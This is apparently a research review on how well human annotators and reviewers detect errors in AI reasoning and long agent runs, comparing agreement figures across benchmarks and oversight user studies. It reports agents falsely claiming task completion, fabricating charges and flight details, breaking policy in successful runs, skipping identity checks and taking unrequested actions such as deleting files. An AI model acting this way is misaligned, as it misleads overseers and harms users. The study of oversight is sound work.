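Recchia and colleagues report agreement among experts for several kinds of material other than physics. Experts judged each sentence separately in arguments about surgery, law and Lojban (an invented language with a strict grammar). For programming problems, they judged whether a program worked.

| Material | Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Does the program solve the problem? | 96.6% | 0.93 |
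| Lojban | Is this sentence flawed? | 84.1% | 0.66 |
| Surgery | Is this sentence flawed? | 79.9% | 0.58 |
| Law | Is this sentence flawed? | 80.3% | about 0.52 |
| Medical exam | Which of five answers is best? | 60.8% | 0.51 |

The last two rows have almost the same kappa, although their raw agreement differs by nearly 20 points. Two people guessing among five answers would match only about 20% of the time, so 60.8% is about 40 points above chance. The law figure also comes from three reviewers and counts as agreement any flaw that at least two of them flagged.

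Agreement was highest for programs, which people can test. The annotators had to supply an input on which a faulty program failed. Agreement fell sharply when the same annotators had to judge two AI-written arguments, one claiming that the program worked and one claiming that it did not.

In 323 of 648 cases, at least one of the two annotators reported a problem with the argument that had reached the right verdict, and in most of these only one did. An AI model then compared their comments and found that the two described the same error in 59.6% of cases where the verdict was wrong, but in only 26.4% of cases where it was right and at least one had objected. Like PRM800K's labellers, the annotators knew that a wrong conclusion meant an error somewhere. DeepMind's readers showed a similar contrast on grade-school mathematics.

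Such a flaw can be slight. In one example, a program was supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, but it skipped repeated heights, so it printed too few when mountains tied. The AI correctly attributed the error to the check for duplicates. One annotator complained that its argument should have explained more specifically what goes wrong, but another expert could reasonably see nothing to correct.

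Physicians reached somewhat higher agreement on planted errors. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models insert mistakes into medical reasoning, such as removing a safety check or inventing a test result. Two physicians agreed on 84.7% of a sample of 5,763 steps (kappa 0.69). They were reviewing errors that software had already planted and located, which may have steered them towards the same labels. The researchers also accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three AI models supported it. They dropped the 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed that test, about 11% of those the physicians reviewed, which again removed disputed material.

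Discussion can raise agreement too. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with bachelor's degrees looked for the first error in each of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. When they disagreed, they saw each other's labels and reasons, disputed or accepted them, and then had another chance to revise their own labels. All three eventually agreed on 72.0% to 92.1% of the solutions kept, depending on the subject, and the researchers discarded about 15% overall. These figures look better than those for ProcessBench, whose experts did not confer. Conferring can correct an oversight, but it can also lead a hesitant annotator to defer to a confident one.

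For the hardest mathematics, *Hard2Verify* employed 52 annotators, who could use the internet, mathematical software and AI models. Grading a model's proof took an average of 90 minutes and reviewing it took 63, and the longest took up to four hours. The paper describes the reviews as agreement checks but gives no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how often reviewers kept the first annotator's label.

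### What the experts disagree about

#### Exploratory reasoning

In the physics pilot, the most disagreement came from *exploratory reasoning*, in which a model tries an approach, finds that it fails and moves on. Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying and dropping an approach is not an error, but that a false claim made along the way is. For example, if a model applies conservation of energy incorrectly and then abandons the idea, the annotator must still mark the incorrect step.

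The rule is clear, but an annotator still has to decide whether the model was asserting something or only trying it out, and this isn't always obvious from the text. Of the 24 errors in solutions that reached the right answer, eight occurred in an exploratory branch or were later repaired, so a different rule could exclude up to a third of them.

In *ARBOR* (2026), a study of failures in long reasoning traces, four language technology researchers judged whether steps flagged by software were real failures, such as abandoning a line of reasoning too early. They couldn't decide from the text in about one in eight of the abandonment cases. One researcher also disagreed with the software about steps in which a model expressed doubt while finishing its work, because the researcher considered such doubt a normal part of finishing.

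#### Omitted justification

How much a solution may leave out is partly a matter of taste, as it was for the mathematicians who disagreed about the Seldens' argument (c). *GTBench* (2026) had experts grade AI-written proofs in graduate-level graph theory. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.77, and the paper attributes the disagreement partly to different ideas of when a proof deserves partial credit.

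A project's rules can settle such questions, but rules differ between projects, and *Hard2Verify* is much stricter than Yeadon and colleagues. If a model writes that a case follows "by a similar argument", its annotators have to work out whether it does. In one Olympiad solution, they marked a step wrong because the model had proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general.

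An omission also has no location of its own, since every line of a proof that leaves out a whole case may be true. *Hard2Verify* tells annotators to mark the last step or, if the gap affects an intermediate result, the step that states that result. This rule makes it easier for annotators to give the same label, but they may then agree because they followed the rule, not because they saw the error in the same place. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of AI solutions to familiar logic puzzles, also has a default rule, which tells evaluators to mark an error when in doubt. Its three evaluators agreed on 89% to 93% of labels, but the paper doesn't correct this for chance, and a shared default can raise agreement even if all three are unsure.

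#### Trivial and fatal errors

Annotators who agree about every error in a proof can still disagree about which one to report. AI-written proofs often contain a minor error before a serious one, so Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked experts to read whole proofs instead of stopping at the first error. The experts recorded *recoverable errors*, such as a slip in notation, separately from the first *fatal error*, which invalidates the argument.

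Yeadon and colleagues count the first false statement as the first error, however minor it is. *FaithSieve* (2026) defines the first error as the earliest step that makes a proof mathematically unreliable, which could well come later. Both definitions are defensible, but a reviewer who has learned one would fail a test based on the other.

#### Where one step ends

Even when a solution has a single mistake and the rule is clear, annotators can disagree because of how the solution is divided into steps. For example, one line might say that the volume of a cone depends on its base area and height, and the next might say V = πr²h, leaving out the factor of one third. Some annotators will mark the second line because it is false, while others will mark the first because it set up the wrong formula. If both statements were in one step, the annotators would all mark that step, without having changed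 their minds about the error.

This is one reason *LSR-Ben*, like ProcessBench, had an AI model re-divide its solutions before labelling. Long steps make agreement easier but are less useful for training a model, because a label on a whole paragraph doesn't identify the faulty line.

The first error can also be ambiguous in solutions designed to have a clear one. For another part of *FindTheFlaws*, experts revised deliberately flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions and tried to give each an unambiguous first error. Recchia and colleagues then gave an AI model the correct and flawed versions of each solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's for only 73.8% of the 191 questions. Some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes, but the researchers note that people can also disagree about whether a misleading but technically true statement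 is an error.

Yeadon and colleagues found that two neighbouring steps were often both defensible as the first error. Accepting either one seems fair, and it raised agreement in their pilot from 43.4% to 64.3%. Some of that increase would be expected by chance, though. Two people picking steps at random from a ten-step trace would choose the same step 10% of the time and land within one step of each other 28% of the time. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives about 0.37 for exact matches and 0.50 when neighbouring steps also count as agreement. If the pilot's traces were about that long, disputes between neighbouring steps explain some of the disagreement, but annotators often placed the error in quite different parts of the trace.

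## How well do people find the faulty step in a long agent trajectory?

When two graduate students independently looked for the step that caused the same long agent run to fail, they chose the same step about 40% of the time, according to *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs. Other projects report agreement of up to 91% on similar tasks, but their annotators mostly worked on shorter runs, sometimes answered an easier question, and often saw an AI model's suggestions while they worked.

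### Why agent runs are harder to check than written solutions

The LongRCA runs come from agents that plan trips, repair software, use a command line, operate websites and handle service requests. A run has 156 recorded steps on average, and the decisive error occurs a median of 48 steps before the end. The average log contains about 182,000 characters, and annotators typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run. Reading the whole log in that time would require reading 75 to 100 characters a second, several times normal reading speed, so they must have skimmed or skipped a good deal.

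People often need evidence from outside a step to judge whether it is wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early dataset of faulty steps from 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, annotators had to visit the same websites to learn whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The logs also leave out the instructions and messages each agent received, recording only what it wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of these runs, nobody could reliably locate the error from such a log.

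Long runs also contain many errors that don't matter. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every error they found in 50 failed runs. Qi and colleagues counted only the errors that all three had marked, which came to 381, or 7.6 per run. Earlier labels had identified one decisive error in each run. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, 22 had no effect on any later step, and 104, about two per run, persisted to the end. An annotator who correctly rules out every repaired or harmless error still has about three candidates per run for the decisive one.

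The annotators found these judgements hard. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a step contained an error and 0.38 on what became of the error. A recovery can be hard to recognise because the agent may never mention it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, including 172 that they did not visibly notice. For instance, an agent might switch pointlessly between two product pages for a while and then select the right product.

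Other errors pass from one agent to the next. If a planning agent gives a wrong instruction and a second agent follows it, the damage appears in the second agent's step. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate desktop computers, the median error stayed hidden for 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. One agent skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. Those figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post.

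Projects count steps differently. A step can be one message from the agent, one executed command, or whatever event the original software logged. Being "within five steps" of the right answer is quite precise in a run of 150 steps but means little in a run of ten. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), annotators mark the interval in which the error began, rather than a single step, and describe how it spread.

### A nightly price read as a two-night total

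In one 223-step LongRCA run, a user asks a team of agents to plan a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for no more than $1,200.

- **Step 72:** A search returns several places to stay, with prices but no indication of whether they are per night.
- **Steps 73 to 77:** In a single message, the accommodation agent saves five candidates and treats each price as the total for two nights. Step 73 records one place at "$483 for 2 nights", and step 74 records another at "$317 for 2 nights".
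- **Step 83:** The agent recommends the $317 place and calculates that $172 of the budget is left.
- **Step 86:** The planning agent assigns the $172 to food and activities.
- **Later steps:** A verifier approves the budget, then checks the accommodation again after the transport changes. The manager corrects a separate arithmetic mistake, reducing the food and activities allowance from $357 to $257. Neither of them questions the $317.
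- **Step 220:** The final itinerary lists the place for both nights without giving its price.

The task comes from the TravelPlanner test, which defines accommodation prices as nightly rates. Two nights therefore cost $634 and the flights cost $596. The total of $1,230 is over budget even without food.

The reference label names the accommodation agent and step 73. This is reasonable because the misreading first appears there, but an equally careful annotator could have chosen differently. The place recorded at step 73 is not the one the agents booked, and the log contains no evidence that the mistake there caused the one at step 74. Someone who traced the costs back from the itinerary would stop at step 74. TravelPlanner's automatic scorer failed the plan for breaking commonsense rules and never ran its budget test, so an annotator might instead have looked for the source of those violations.

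### Which step counts as the faulty one?

For Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues call an error *decisive* if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, assuming the earlier steps stayed the same and everything afterwards went correctly. Annotators look for the earliest decisive error.

Taken literally, this definition covers too many mistakes. If everything afterwards goes correctly, fixing any mistake leads to success as long as the task could still be saved at that point. That includes a slip the agent repaired two steps later, so the earliest decisive error would often be the first mistake in the run. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistakes, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that seriousness can be subjective. Annotators also usually imagine what would have happened instead of rerunning the agent to find out.

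LongRCA's annotators look for the root-cause step. By definition, an error that was repaired doesn't count. If an agent carries out a faulty instruction, the root cause is the instruction, and if a verifier misses an error, the root cause is the step that introduced it.

Chen and colleagues treat verifiers in the opposite way. Their annotators look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. The run can still be saved until a verifier meant to catch the error has checked the work, so the faulty step is the one where the verifier misses the error.

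*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in failed runs by command-line coding agents: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions were step 7, about step 12 and about step 16, respectively. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to the failure, rather than a single faulty step. If an agent keeps repeating a search that returns nothing useful, for example, every attempt after the first counts as a contributing step.

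The table applies these definitions to the travel run. Only the step 73 entry is a published label, and the other entries are what the definitions seem to imply.

| What annotators look for | Used by | Likely answer in the travel run |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error that nobody repairs | LongRCA | Step 73 |
| Point at which failure becomes inevitable | Chen and colleagues | A check at which the verifier accepts the $317 |
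| First visible sign of the error | Zhao and colleagues, as one of three points | Perhaps none, since no later message contradicts the price |
| Every step that contributed | *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* | Steps 74, 83 and 86, and probably the failed checks |

Anyone who compares a reviewer's answers with a set of labels therefore needs to know which definition the labels follow. A reviewer who names the verifier's check as the faulty step in the travel run has understood the failure but would get no credit under LongRCA's labels.

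### How often the LongRCA annotators agreed

The 22 LongRCA annotators were master's and doctoral students in computer science, and they all used the same definition of a root-cause step. For each run, they read the task, the log and the automatic scorer's verdict, then named the responsible role (such as the accommodation agent) and the root-cause step, and explained their choice. To help them navigate the log, an AI model summarised the run, with instructions to describe the activity without judging what had caused the failure.

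The students first practised on 100 runs. In the main phase, two or three students independently annotated each of 294 runs, which gives 310 pairs of annotations to compare.

| | Practice (296 pairs) | Main phase (310 pairs) | Main phase, pairs naming the same role (205) | Main phase, pairs naming different roles (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same role | 53.7% | 66.1% | – | – |
| Exactly the same step | 24.7% | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
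| Within five steps | 37.8% | 50.3% | 67.3% | 17.1% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 46.6% | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |

Little of the disagreement here was between neighbouring steps, though some of the disagreement over the physics traces was. Of the 185 main-phase pairs of annotators who chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other, while 118 chose steps more than 20 apart. Most of these annotators evidently disagreed about why the run failed.

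Some of the 66.1% agreement on the role would be expected by chance, because some runs have only two roles to choose from and none has more than seven. If the runs with several annotations had the same mix of tasks and roles as the whole set, two people picking roles at random, each role at its usual rate, would agree about 30% of the time, and kappa for the role would be about 0.51. For the exact step, chance agreement in such long runs is close to zero, so kappa is about 0.40.

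Agreement improved considerably after the practice phase. The students changed how they navigated the logs, searched for causes and recorded evidence, while the definition and the decision rules stayed the same. Practice may well have helped, but the two phases used different runs, and the practice runs could have been harder.

Two experts settled the disagreements to produce the final labels, and the team re-examined all 1,200 runs and dropped 60, which would have removed some mistakes. Still, 747 of the 1,041 main-phase runs had only one annotator, so most of the labels started as one student's opinion, and a second student would often have disagreed. The labels are more reliable for comparing AI tools than for judging a single run. When the researchers replaced the final labels with the choices of randomly selected annotators, the same tool was the most accurate at finding the exact step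 in all 10,000 trials.

Experts working on shorter runs had trouble too. The median Who&When run has only ten steps, but three specialists in AI agents spent 84 hours on the 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run. Each specialist labelled a third of the runs and was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed, so we can't tell from the final labels how often they would have agreed independently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also left out most of one group of runs because the long logs were too laborious to annotate.

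### Why other projects report higher agreement

Four other projects report much better agreement than LongRCA. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experts labelled all 8,509 agent messages in 1,000 runs. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed command-line runs. Qi and colleagues built TrajErrBench from customer-service and software-repair runs. For *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labelled coding-agent runs themselves, and a second person independently labelled 15% of them.

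| Set | Average steps per run | What annotators decided | Agreement | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongRCA | 156 | One root-cause step | 40.3% | Summaries without judgements |
| AgentProcessBench | 8.5 | A label for every step | 89.1% (kappa 0.77) | Labels from three models |
| Command-line study | 42 | Several labels, including three points in time | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94 | A complete draft |
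| TrajErrBench, customer service | 29 | One decisive step | 91.2% (kappa 0.91) | Labels from three models |
| TrajErrBench, software repair | 120 | One decisive step | 66.7% (kappa 0.67) | Labels from three models |
| CodeTracer | 20 to 44, depending on the agent software | One decisive step | Kappa 0.73 | None described |

#### An easier question

AgentProcessBench's 89.1% measures how often annotators gave a step the same label, not how often they found the same faulty step. They labelled each message as helpful, neutral or harmful, and after an error they had to keep marking the steps that depended on it as harmful until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. Suppose two annotators label a ten-step run identically, except that one marks every step from step 4 onward as harmful and the other starts at step 6. They agree on eight of the ten labels but disagree about where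 the run went wrong.

The agreement range for the command-line study, 0.78 to 0.94, also covers several kinds of label, so agreement on the decisive step alone could be anywhere in that range.

#### Shorter runs

TrajErrBench provides the best comparison of short and long runs, because the same pool of 20 annotators worked on both under the same rules. They agreed with each other far more often on the customer-service runs, which average 29 steps, than on the software runs, which average 120. But the runs also differ in subject. For customer service, the annotators could see which database requirements the agent had failed to meet, and this may have led them almost directly to the faulty action. Finding the faulty step from a failing software test usually takes more work.

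Annotators can disagree even when runs are short. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experienced AI engineers to annotate 289 runs, which averaged 33 steps in one group and 8 in the other. The engineers could flag as many steps as they liked. All three flagged only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them flagged, and just one engineer flagged 56.1%. These shares imply that when one engineer flagged a step, any given colleague had also flagged it only about 48% of the time.

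The researchers conclude that a failed run often has several plausible causes, depending on how the reader thinks the agents should have approached the task. For example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The point is fair, but the study probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers deliberately gave the engineers no guidance on which approach to treat as correct. Still, LongRCA's students had detailed rules and disagreed more often than not, so rules alone don't solve the problem.

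#### Dropping the disputed runs

TrajErrBench's annotators originally labelled 110 software runs. Qi and colleagues kept the 86 on which at least two of the three annotators had chosen the same step, and calculated agreement only for those. Including the other 24, on which no two annotators agreed, lowers agreement between pairs of annotators from 66.7% to about 52%.

LongRCA's 40.3% was measured before its experts resolved or removed anything, so it is fairer to compare it with 52%. More than half of the apparent gap between the two sets therefore comes from leaving out the disputed runs. The remaining 12 points could easily come from differences in length, subject matter or the help annotators received.

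#### Drafts and hints from AI models

Annotating long runs takes so much work that many projects now have AI models do part of it. In the command-line study, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a full annotation with supporting evidence, and two people then independently reviewed the run and settled every label. AgentProcessBench and TrajErrBench showed their annotators labels proposed by three AI models. Duan and colleagues had two models annotate each run and used the models' disagreements to help decide which cases human reviewers should examine most closely. An error that both models missed would have been less likely to get a close look. *ReCast* (2026) relies most on models, with three of them voting on the root-cause step. At least two agreed in 1,112 of its 1,496 failed runs, and people reviewed only the other 384.

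Showing two annotators the same draft could raise their agreement without making either of them more accurate. If each independently keeps the draft's answer in 80% of runs, they will agree in at least 64% of runs, however little their own judgements have in common. This is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for some of the high figures. Testing it would require some annotators to work without a draft, or with one that deliberately names the wrong step.

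The evidence so far is indirect. In AgentProcessBench, the final labels matched each AI model's labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that their experts judged independently. The experts agreed with each other on 89% of steps, so wholesale copying from the models is unlikely. But an expert who was unsure about a step could still have adopted the label most of the models gave, and doubtful steps are where independent annotators would otherwise disagree.

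Qi and colleagues published a similar check for TrajErrBench. On the software runs, GPT-5.4's suggestions matched the final human labels 55.8% of the time, but when the same model later took the finished benchmark, it found the labelled step in only 10.5% of the runs. Annotators following its suggestions may partly explain the difference. It could also be because the model had the correct task specification and the details of the failing tests when it made the suggestions, but had neither when it took the benchmark.

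CodeTracer is evidence that people can agree fairly well without such drafts. Its annotators worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the problem. Each annotator had the reference solution and handled all the runs for a given task, which covered 15 combinations of model and agent software, so they knew the task far better than someone who sees it once for half an hour. The annotators also wrote the paper, so they presumably shared an understanding of the definition that hired annotators would lack.

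### Annotators knew that something had gone wrong

Nearly all these agreement figures come from runs that had already failed. The annotators knew there was an error to find, and many also had the failing tests or a correct solution. CodeTracer's method of working backwards is possible only because a test has already detected the failure. These studies measure localisation once a failure is known, so they provide no hit rate or false-alarm rate for people who don't know whether a run contains an error.

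The annotators also had the benefit of hindsight. Someone watching the travel agents at step 73 would have seen a price saved in a plausible form. A reader can recognize the mistake only if they know that the prices are nightly, and must add up the final bill to see its consequences.

AgentProcessBench is the main exception, because 472 of its 1,000 runs succeeded. Its annotators marked 4% to 14% of the steps in those runs as incorrect or harmful, depending on the type of task. However, Fan and colleagues calculated their 89.1% agreement over all the runs together, so it is unclear from that figure whether people agree as well about bad steps in successful runs as in failed ones.

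## What do reviewers miss when an agent appears to have succeeded?

The annotators who searched failed runs for a faulty step knew there was one to find. Someone who gives an agent a task and comes back later usually finds a message that the job is done. But the agent may have reached the right end state by breaking a rule, like the support agent that refunds the right customer without checking their identity, or the end state may be wrong in a way that is hard to see.

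### Rule-breaking in successful runs

To find out how often agents break rules on the way to a right result, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then read the transcripts as a judge. A successful run kept its credit only if it also passed six checks:

- The agent's actions followed company policy.
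- Its statements about the policy were true.
- It had done what it claimed to have done.
- The prices, dates and other data it gave matched what its tools had returned.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's direct questions.

Cao and colleagues call a success that fails any of these checks a *corrupt success*.

| Agent | Tasks | Successful runs | Successful runs that passed all six checks | Share of successes with a violation |
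|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Some of these violations would matter a lot to a customer. Mistral's included wrong refund calculations and invented flight details. GPT-5 took actions that the policy forbade and repeatedly promised an action without making the tool call. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the six checks don't account for severity, so a single misleading remark about the policy disqualifies a run, just as a forbidden refund does.

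The researchers read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They did not give the same review to the successes it had passed, so the true shares of corrupt successes could be higher. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, which may have made its figures look better.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report an even higher share for an older model in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check each run against them. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score in 58 of the runs they analysed, but it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of those (83%).

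Most of the violations were trivial. The most common was sending the customer a message and making a tool call at the same time, which the agent's instructions forbid. Claude did this in 128 of its 140 runs, successful or not, so this violation alone could account for the 83%. In one run with a perfect score, the agent cancelled two duplicate reservations for a customer who had seven, as she had asked. AgentPex marked the agent down for saying that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. The second criticism is more reasonable, because a cancellation can fail without producing an error, but the requirement to check came from a plan that the AI grader had written itself.

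AgentPex also found some serious violations. Another model, o4-mini, skipped required authentication seven times in 140 runs and changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity. A count that gives these violations the same weight as a chatty remark is a poor measure of risk. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who receive an alert for every small deviation will soon stop paying attention.

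AI graders found nearly all the violations in both projects, and people mostly checked what the graders had flagged. Neither project tested whether someone reading the transcripts unaided would have noticed the violations.

A search of recent preprints found no study of how often people catch a harmful step in a run whose end state is correct. To measure this, researchers would need to give reviewers successful runs, some with a harmful step and some without, and count hits and false alarms. Existing user studies instead test whether people notice that a plausible result is wrong, or whether they refuse a bad action when the agent proposes it.

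### Wrong answers from web agents

An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it succeeded. In *CURA* (2026), a study of an agent that operates desktop software, the agent claimed to have finished in 64 of 71 failed runs (90%). It fully solved about four tasks in five. If it also claimed completion in every successful run, nearly one in five of its completion claims were false.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people catch such failures, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web and logs its actions with screenshots.

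In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right total. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it.

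#### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants had found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries and tested them in a second study:

- The *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes.
- The *Citation* summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The *Specification* listed the requirements of the task, with a tick for each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

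Participants reviewed finished runs and said whether each answer was correct. They could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. They had access to the full log throughout. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Mean time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
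| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 9 min 2 s |

The Specification did best but took the longest. Each summary came with its own set of tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by citing the process. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that the steps "seem logical". This is the reverse of outcome bias, because a sensible-looking process made a wrong result look right. A sensible plan is some evidence for the answer, but an agent with a sensible plan can still take the wrong price from the page. The Flowchart displayed the plan most prominently, which may be why people caught the fewest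 errors with it.

The two effects could also reinforce each other, because a reviewer who finds either the result or the process plausible has a reason to look less closely at the other.

#### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants reviewed four finished runs with it and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per run.

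Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary log, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The difference came entirely from two right answers that they rejected when using the ordinary log.

When participants caught an error, their average time was 230 seconds with the new interface, down from 271, although with so few people the true saving could be zero. The interface also changed their confidence, measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

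| Judgement | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary log, people were noticeably less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so a manager could have used their confidence to decide which runs to check again. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in misplaced confidence is wide, ranging from almost no effect to a very large one.

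The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed. The interface based the ticks on the agent's own account of the run, so it showed a tick if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

### Code that passes its checks

In software, passing tests can make faulty work look finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 programmers, mostly at an intermediate level in Python, completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, meaning one that passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

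In one task, the agent had to total each gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Anyone who tested a charge with an equal refund would have seen a nonzero total instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). The rate was 75% for the billing task but 8% for a scheduling task in which the code merged back-to-back classes. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

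In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work could not have revealed the defect.

| What participants did | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. They missed the most defects when they relied on generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, they saw the evidence but misread it.

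Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

#### What made the programmers more careful

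Two parts of Dissanayake and colleagues' study might have made participants more alert, although it did not test a tool for improving oversight. One was feedback after three tasks on how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They went beyond the required checks about equally often in both rounds, and their confidence hardly changed, but they recognised the defect more often in the second. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

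Seeing a visible failure may also have made participants more careful, but one success afterwards may have been enough to undo this. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Similar defects also go unnoticed outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which an agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds apps, wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the faulty check was released in more than 170 apps.

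### Refusing an action before it happens

A reviewer can also judge an agent's actions one at a time, as it asks for permission. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The extra actions resemble bad steps in a successful run, because the assistant could finish the tasks with or without them.

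One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. On average they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Counting a refused necessary action as a false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of 5.9% and a d′ of about 1.8.

| Unrequested action | People who allowed it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 12 |
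| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

Excluding the phone call, which is fairly harmless, the group blocked about 68%. Even so, about a third allowed the assistant to permanently delete a file or read private messages. The study measured what people permitted, so it can't separate failing to notice a problem from not minding it. For example, a person may notice that nobody asked for travel insurance and still want it.

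Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower. They set 114 of their 140 rules to make the assistant ask for approval each time, and when it asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan recruited some of this group separately, after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

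Finding a bad step in a finished log is probably harder than refusing one in a prompt, where the reviewer has to decide on a single action. The people who approved all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action.

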